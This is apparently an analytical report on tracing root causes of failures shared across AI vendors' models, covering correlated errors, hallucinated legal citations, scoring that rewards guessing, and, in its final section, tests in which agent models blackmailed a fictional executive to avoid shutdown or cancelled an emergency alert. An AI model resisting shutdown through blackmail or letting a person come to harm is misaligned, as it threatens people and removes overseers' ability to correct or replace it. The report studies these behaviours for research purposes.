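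Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the method of difference to study cognitive biases, such as favouring a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Because fine-tuning results vary slightly between runs, they trained each of the four combinations three times with different random settings, then scored every model on 32 biases. If the biases came from the example answers, models trained on the same examples should have similar scores, whereas if they came from pretraining, models with the same base should.

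The models' scores clustered more by base model than by example answers. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by example answers gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

This is fairly good evidence that pretraining matters more than example answers for these biases. However, the groups overlap heavily, and the two main base models differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible.

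### A calculation with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare the value of recurrence with the value of an intervention. It gives the probability of a cause Cᵢ after some evidence E:

P(Cᵢ | E) = P(E | Cᵢ) P(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Cⱼ) P(Cⱼ).

P(Cᵢ) is the probability of the cause before the evidence, and P(E | Cᵢ), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if that cause were true. The denominator adds up the product of these two terms for all the causes, so that the resulting probabilities sum to 100%.

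The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher considers four possible causes of a failure and starts by giving each a probability of 25%. She learns that the failure has appeared in several vendors' models, then runs a base model and finds the failure there too.

| Cause | At the start | Likelihood of recurrence across vendors | After recurrence | Likelihood of the base-model result | After both |
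|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 25% | 0.6 | 41% | 0.7 | 83% |
| Fine-tuning objective | 25% | 0.4 | 28% | 0.1 | 8% |
| System prompt | 25% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Deployment pressure | 25% | 0.4 | 28% | 0.1 | 8% |

The first step gives pretraining a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 divided by (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.4) × 0.25, or about 41%. Recurrence nearly eliminates the system prompt but hardly separates the other three causes, because all of them made recurrence reasonably likely. The base-model result is seven times as likely under pretraining as under any rival, and it accounts for most of the increase in pretraining's probability. Without any knowledge of other vendors, it would have raised that probability from 25% to 70%.

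The opposite result would also have been informative. If the base model had not shown the failure, the probability that pretraining was the cause would have fallen to 19%, with fine-tuning and deployment pressure at 38% each. Those two would still have been tied, so the researcher would have needed another test to separate them.

The likelihoods are guesses, but the conclusion after an intervention is less sensitive to them. For example, someone who thinks competition explains most of what vendors do might raise the likelihood of recurrence under deployment pressure from 0.4 to 0.6. Deployment pressure and pretraining would then each have a probability of 36% after recurrence, but the base-model result would still raise pretraining to 80%.

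The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the four causes is at work, which is often false for language models. It further assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause.

### Incident counts and exposure

A failure can look more common in one vendor's product simply because more people use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one chatbot has 80 recorded incidents and 800 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 20 million users. The rate is

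rate = incidents / exposure,

where exposure is the amount of use from which the incidents came. This gives 0.1 incidents per million users for the larger product and 0.5 for the smaller one. The product with an eighth of the incidents has five times the rate.

If the incidents were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain that gap. A count of 10 is compatible with a true average of roughly 5 to 18, and even the low end gives a rate more than twice the larger product's. But if seven of the ten came from one faulty update, those seven would be evidence about little more than that update.

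The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, because one person may open a chatbot once a month while another works with it all day. Conversations or completed tasks would be a better measure, but outsiders can rarely count them. Press attention distorts the comparison further. If a failure of the larger product were twice as likely to be recorded, the real difference in rates would be tenfold.

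How often a failure seems to recur also depends on how much each model is used. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations may soon appear in every popular chatbot and never in a small vendor's, even if all the models share the weakness. Limited use also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because a failure that reappears after a month without any may never have been fixed. If a vendor sees no failures in n independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a failure that used to occur once in two million conversations, the vendor would need about six million without one before it could be fairly confident of any improvement.

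### Vendors that are not independent

Five vendors with the same failure might seem to provide five confirmations of a cause, but their models resemble each other for many reasons. Statisticians use the following formula to work out how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of observations and r the average correlation between them. Five vendors with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding vendors helps very little, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.7 in this case.

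Ignoring this can badly distort a Bayesian calculation. In the invented example, recurrence favoured pretraining over fine-tuning by 1.5 to 1. A researcher who treated five vendors as separate confirmations and multiplied that ratio by itself five times would get 7.6 to 1, which is stronger than the base-model test. With an effective number of 1.5, the ratio would be only about 1.8 to 1. (The formula is about the precision of averages, so this use of it is a rough guide.)

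Different language models can make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

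Some items are hard for everyone, which could make models' errors correlate even if the models share no ingredient. Kohli checked this by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the correlation, though the items could still have features that mislead models and not people.

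*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for five models. The variance in their combined votes was about 3.1 times what independent models would give, so the five together were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three vendors, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

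These figures don't measure how correlated incidents are across vendors, and nobody seems to have measured that. Flattery may well be correlated more strongly or more weakly across vendors than wrong answers to a test. But models' errors are correlated on such different tasks that it would be rash to assume incidents are independent.

### Shared data or shared methods

Studies of correlated errors have not yet identified which shared ingredient leads models to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues analysed 349 downloadable models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random choice. Coming from the same company raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6.

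*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 models' estimates of unknown quantities. The models' average errors on each item had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. The study gives three possible explanations: similar training text, properties of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. An audit found likely mistakes in only 5.5% of items, and removing those items made little difference, which leaves training text and properties of the questions as the remaining explanations.

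Choosing models from different families does help a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly. That rate equals

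p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two inaccurate models will often make the same mistake even if ρ is zero.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures similarity more directly, by compressing pairs of answers from 38 models with ordinary software that shrinks two texts more when they contain similar patterns. Models whose answers had less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest (average partial correlation of −0.22), and Tieman and Markou point out that the patterns could come from the weights, later training, prompts or sampling settings.

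Rival vendors share both text and methods, so correlations between their finished models are unlikely to show which of the two causes a shared failure. Experiments on successive stages of one model are more informative. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied why models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers. But a single example that used the model's most common metaphor could make that metaphor appear much more often.

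Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without fine-tuning. A plain request produced varied metaphors. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while the OLMo and Qwen base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify sameness but not introduce it. This conclusion seems too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. The experiments also covered only one task and five topics.

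Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, put more weight on fine-tuning. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model along three post-training routes and measured how much of its variety in meaning remained on 15 tasks. The "Think" route began with example answers written by two other models and lost 62% of the variety at that step. The "Instruct" route used examples from more sources and lost 38% at the same step, but lost more later. The Think route ended with 38% of the original variety and the Instruct route with 34%. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without example answers or training on preferences, kept 93%.

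Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between "Think" and "Instruct" to data, since both models used the same sequence of methods. However, the "Instruct" model started from the "Think" model after its first step, which somewhat confounds the comparison. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also finds that training on more example answers reduces variety further.

These results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The base model seems to supply the favourite answers, and fine-tuning seems to determine how completely they displace the alternatives. "Shared data" therefore includes the example answers used in fine-tuning as well as the pretraining text. The example answers for Olmo's "Think" route came from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and "Instruct" used several GPT models, so a habit can pass from one vendor's model to another's through these answers.

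The same possibility complicates the base-model test. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base model needed little prompting because its pretraining text may have contained many assistant-style examples. A recent base model may therefore have learned from its pretraining text a failure that originated in another company's fine-tuning.

### Broad labels and combined causes

Broad labels can make unrelated failures look like the same failure recurring. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that offers generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up the customer's orders. Another company's agent might give similar advice because its trainers rewarded bland answers. A repository could file both under "unhelpful advice", and anyone who applied the method of agreement would be searching for a common cause that doesn't exist. A better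 approach is to record the conditions under which each failure appears and test whether the same change stops both.

How researchers group outputs can also affect which remedy they recommend. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. A vendor would have to retrain models that could produce only two ideas, but a different prompt might be enough for models that already produce rarer ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting did increase variety.

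Even a well-defined failure may have more than one cause. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version and examines the components that carry a stated opinion through to the answer. These components already had an effect in the base model. After fine-tuning, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect (0.116 on average, up from 0.051), while the components that retrieve the correct answer had hardly changed. Pretraining therefore supplied the mechanism for this model's sycophancy, and fine-tuning strengthened it.

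Ablations can give confusing results when a failure has more than one possible cause. If a failure requires both a weakness from pretraining and a particular reward signal, removing either will stop it, and two teams could each correctly claim to have found a root cause. If either condition is enough by itself, removing one at a time will change nothing, and researchers may wrongly rule out both. They can resolve this by testing all four combinations of the two conditions, as Itzhak and colleagues did with base models and example answers. Few vendors are likely to do this routinely, because each combination requires another training run.

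### The objection from accident research

People who study industrial accidents have long distrusted the phrase "root cause". Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributes several disasters to many factors acting together, "each one necessary but singly insufficient", so calling one of them the root would be arbitrary. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, adds that the search for causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", meaning that investigators stop when it is practical. NASA's rule, for example, allows an analyst to stop when the data run out. Professional fashion also influences which causes investigators find. They mostly found technical faults in one period and human error in a later one.

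On this view, an investigator who concludes that the reward signal caused the flattery may have stopped there only because they were a machine-learning engineer. An economist might have traced the cause further back, to competition for users. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call this trap "root cause seduction" and warn that an organisation that assumes a single root cause will fix symptoms, leave the process that produced them in place, and have the same accident again.

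Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. In another paper, she proposes an alternative model based on systems theory, meant to help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones.

Much of this criticism applies to AI vendors. A company that removes one flattering phrase after another while keeping the same reward signals is doing what the MIT notes describe. If the flattery returns after such a fix, that is evidence that the company has not changed the underlying process.

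The objection is less damaging if a root cause is any condition whose removal would permanently prevent the failure, even if it is not the only such condition or the last in the chain. If Reason is right that each factor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that particular disaster. The investigator's stopping rule affects which conditions are listed, but an experiment can still establish whether removing one of them stops the failure.

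Ablations tend to produce more evidence for technical causes than for organisational ones, even where both were necessary, because vendors can remove a reward signal or a line in a prompt but not competitive pressure. An ablation can also show that a failure stopped in the tested version without showing that it won't return. If the company is still under the same pressure, it may adopt a different signal that has the same effect, which would become apparent only in later versions.

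## Invented facts and citations in every vendor's models

When a language model has no reliable basis for an answer, it often produces a plausible false one, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. A DeepSeek model was also asked for his birthday three times and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three wrong dates.

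Most errors like these go unrecorded. Court filings are an exception, because a judge or opposing lawyer who looks up an invented case won't find it and may say so in a public document. Invented citations are therefore probably the best-documented failure of language models in ordinary use.

### From one case to more than two thousand

In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in Mata v. Avianca after lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over an injury cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting the publicity to deter other lawyers, and called that assumption naive.

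Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 1,352 cases in April 2026 and, according to freeCodeCamp, 1,633 in late June. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

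The most detailed count comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. When Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October, it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

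Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest in the United States because court information is easier to get there, so the American share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. Other countries also have many cases. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases when he wrote *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). A senior crown prosecutor recently cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in England. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the precedent apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

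The database usually does not identify the model responsible. For 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries, the field for the tool contains only "Implied" or "Unidentified". Vaquill found a named tool in 117 entries. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity, while some 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These entries show that the failure recurs across vendors, though Copilot and Perplexity add little independent evidence because they can run other companies' models. The counts cannot be used to rank the vendors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each tool.

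### What the growth can show

A case reaches the database only after a chain of events, which we can write as

recorded cases = F × u × h × m × d,

where F is the number of filings, u the share prepared with AI, h the chance that the AI invents something, m the chance that nobody removes it before filing, and d the chance that a court notices, writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Only h describes the model. The number of American lawyer entries rose about fiftyfold between 2023 and 2025, and it is hard to believe that h rose by anything like that. More use and better detection must explain most of the increase.

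The same difficulty applies to the recent decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth as of 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem. The latest counts are probably incomplete as well. The database grew by 551 cases between late June and 10 October, compared with 376 cases for the third quarter, so Charlotin was presumably still finding older decisions. A decision can also come months after the filing, so a case from early 2026 may reflect a model from 2025.

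Scientific papers allow a better estimate of how common invented references are. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 alone. That is one for every 755 references in the audit, which also covers earlier years, so the rate for 2025 must be higher. False references became much more common after language models came into wide use, especially in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggests AI assistance. Scientists and lawyers use different databases and face different penalties, so the failure is unlikely to be caused by something peculiar to legal work.

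### Products built for lawyers

Vendors of legal research software usually try to prevent hallucination through retrieval, in which the product searches a collection of real documents and gives the results to the model along with the question. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products of this kind. If missing information were the only cause of hallucination, retrieval should nearly eliminate it. The study tested an earlier generation of products, and current rates may well be lower.

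The failure has also occurred in practice. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court to using CoCounsel, an assistant offered with the legal database Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that a product from a reputable legal technology company can still carry this risk. In another appeal, Fletcher v. Experian, the lawyer named two legal products among her sources, but the court did not determine which had produced the errors. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

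These cases show that retrieval does not fully solve the problem. They reveal less about the underlying model, because a legal assistant can fail when its search finds the wrong document, the model misreads the right one, or the model adds something that no document contains.

### Users who file without checking

Each of these incidents also required someone to file the text unchecked. Looking up a citation takes minutes and would expose a nonexistent one, so in nearly every case the missing check was a root cause of the harm in court, though not of the model's false answer.

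Training and embarrassment have not reliably fixed the problem. freeCodeCamp describes an urgent brief with over 40 false citations, which Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advises OpenAI, filed in April 2026 and opposing lawyers caught. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick (2026) describes how lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one containing more. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Because the cases were real, the errors were harder to spot than an invented name.

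Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and says it is no wonder they depend on free or cheap AI tools. People without lawyers may also have no access to a legal database in which to check a citation. This probably helps explain why they make up a large share of the record, and it makes telling users to check citations a weaker remedy than it sounds.

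### Why a base model makes errors even from perfect text

Kalai and colleagues offer the most developed explanation of why models produce false statements. They prove that a base model that fits its pretraining text well will make some errors even if that text contains none.

They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of each. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to statements in E. They then relate writing to an easier task, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half drawn from the training text and half picked at random from the errors. A simple rule labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the pile that this rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

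err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ.

The rule can go wrong in two ways, and each implies that the model sometimes writes falsehoods. If the rule accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. If the rule rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. A well-fitted model puts about as much total probability on statements below this threshold as the training text does, and δ is the difference between the two. Valid statements below the threshold can take up at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so errors get the rest. The factor of 2 appears because mistakes on each half of the pile are weighted by one half in errᵢᵢᵥ.

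The bound would mean little if δ were large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If δ were not close to zero, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's fit, and pretraining finds such improvements. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

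The bound matters for facts like birthdays. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so the rule can do little better than chance for someone who never appears in the training text. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, and current models rarely misspell a word.

To predict how often a model will face a fact it never saw, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. They call the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once the singleton rate, sr. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that with at least 99% probability

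err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18%. With only a million examples the guarantee falls to about 8%, so the simple version of the result (20% of facts seen once, 20% errors) holds only for very large collections. The errors need not fall on the facts that appeared once, which the model may have memorised. Those facts indicate how many others are missing.

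Court citations fit this account. The official reference for the Farris decision is 171 F.4th 920, which gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. A model can learn this format from thousands of examples, but the format doesn't determine the numbers. Famous cases appear in the training text many times and obscure ones perhaps once or never, so a model asked for an obscure precedent is prone to produce a citation that looks right but matches no real case.

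Besides missing facts, Kalai and colleagues consider other sources of error: a model may copy falsehoods from its training text or be poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before answering, counted correctly.

### How grading rewards a guess

The proof applies to base models and does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning could bring a model much closer to this behavior, so a separate explanation is needed for why models still hallucinate after fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to the way the field grades its models.

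Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the guess pays, and it would still pay at 1%. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess is worth

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8,

and abstaining is better. The penalty has to be large enough, however. At one-ninth of a point the 10% guess exactly breaks even, and below that it still pays.

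The effect on a leaderboard can be large. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400, while the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. Ordinary grading puts the guesser ahead by 640 to 600, although the guesser gave 360 false answers. With a one-point penalty for each false answer, it would lose by 280 to 600. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading instructions could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

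They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9. They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring because they doubt that additional hallucination tests would outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

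### Rates by vendor and version

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. In late 2025 only four of 40 models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

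Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

It measures what a model does with the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The October 2026 version of the test omits questions that had become too easy, so the comparison between the two versions is approximate.

| Vendor | Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
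|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 63.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | 72.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | about 57% |
| Liquid AI | LFM3-1.7B | 1.1 | 8% |

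The figure for Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67, which imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrong. The two Opus figures come from The Decoder, which reported a rise of 14 points to 50%.

The rate for Google's models did not change between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, then fell from 88% to 4% in about a year. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, but both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 answered more readily than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's share of right answers was 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, but its share of wrong answers rose by about as much, so the net score did not change.

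A model with modest knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B is very small, so it must reach its 8% rate by often declining to answer. Gemini 4 also seems to miss some right answers by declining. Its net score is below 64, the lowest of Fable 5.2's three best results, and it made few errors, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error would do. A lawyer preparing a brief should probably choose the one that declines, while someone answering trivia questions might not.

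These recall tests show that the tendency to answer without knowing varies greatly between vendors and can change greatly between versions. Gemini 4 declined or gave a partial answer to 96% of the questions it did not get right. A base model trained to imitate ordinary text would be unlikely to behave that way, so Google almost certainly changed something in fine-tuning, though the scores don't show what. Because the tests cover only recall, they don't measure how often a chatbot with web search invents a citation in daily use.

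### Data, objective or use

The pretraining half of the explanation by Kalai and colleagues is a proof, so any dispute has to be about how well its assumptions fit real models. Those assumptions are simplified. For example, a long biography with one wrong date counts as an error in the same way as an entirely invented one, and every reply has to be right, wrong or an abstention. Most of the other simplifications, such as error-free training text, make the problem look easier than it is.

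Some hallucinations do not come from missing knowledge. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. Shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had stated an answer in their first words, and the false claims followed from it. More facts in the training text would not have prevented these errors, but working through the problem before answering might have.

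The half about grading is plausible but has much less evidence. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model optimised for the usual benchmarks should guess, but they did not test this by training one model with a penalty for errors and another without. Nor did they show how closely vendors' reward signals resemble those benchmarks. A vendor that rewards answers users like might encourage confident guesses, as it might encourage sycophancy, even if every benchmark penalised them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for a vendor, which can choose its own reward signals. Google's Gemini 4 also reached 4% on a dedicated hallucination test, which casts some doubt on the researchers' view that such tests would not be enough.

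Recurrence across vendors does little to settle these questions, because overlapping training text, similar rewards and hurried users would each produce it. Differences between models are more informative. If gaps in the pretraining data were enough to cause hallucination, a tiny model with many gaps could not have a hallucination rate of only 8%. The gaps appear to determine which questions a model cannot answer correctly, while fine-tuning strongly influences whether it answers them anyway.

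A vendor could test whether scoring contributes to invented citations by fine-tuning one base model twice, once with wrong answers scored the same as "I don't know" and once with wrong answers scored lower, then asking both versions for precedents on obscure points of law. Giving each version to lawyers with and without an automatic citation check would also measure how much the way people use the model contributes. The check is the easiest of these changes to make, and a court or law firm could require it without waiting for a vendor to retrain a model.

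## Blackmail in tests, and the case for pretraining data

The best-known examples of language models attempting blackmail come from tests, unlike the invented citations that lawyers have filed in real courts. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to avoid replacement or to reach a goal. The company, emails and victim in the blackmail test were fictional, and the researchers knew of no such case in actual use. The study still helps identify root causes because Anthropic later ran experiments to learn why its models had behaved this way and published the results.

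### The Summit Bridge scenario

In the main scenario, the model monitors email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. VentureBeat describes a run in which Claude wrote to Johnson that the board and others would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and other developers. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces their chart of five models, with 100 runs for each. The researchers adapted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, because those two misread the original prompt, and also for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. iAfrica reports much lower blackmail rates for these three models.

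| Vendor | Model | Scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Standard | 96% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Standard | 80% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | Standard | 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Standard | 79% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Adapted | 12% |
| OpenAI | o3 | Adapted | 9% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Adapted | 1% |

Some models blackmailed Johnson even when the replacement model had the same goals, so a conflict of goals wasn't necessary. Explicit rules in the prompt, such as a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but didn't eliminate the behavior.

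The researchers concluded that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). It was reasonable to suspect a shared cause, since rival vendors train on overlapping text and fine-tune in similar ways. However, the models were also tested on the same scenario, which the researchers had tailored to Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. That scenario gave every model the opportunity for blackmail, but it doesn't explain why so many took it.

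Differences between one company's models complicate the idea of a shared cause. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Claude Sonnet 3.6 did so in 93% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic very probably trained both on much of the same text, so the shared text alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Three possible causes

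In May 2026 Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out three explanations for the blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models:

- Faulty safety rewards had encouraged it by accident.
- It had spread from other training, such as training meant to improve the model's skills.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

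A base model continues whatever text it is given. Fine-tuning makes one kind of continuation, the words of a helpful assistant called Claude, much more likely in situations that resemble the training examples. In other situations, the model may fall back on pretraining. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. An agent that reads company email and finds plans for its own shutdown is in a very different situation, and its prompt resembles the opening of a thriller. The most likely continuation may then be whatever an AI usually does in such a story.

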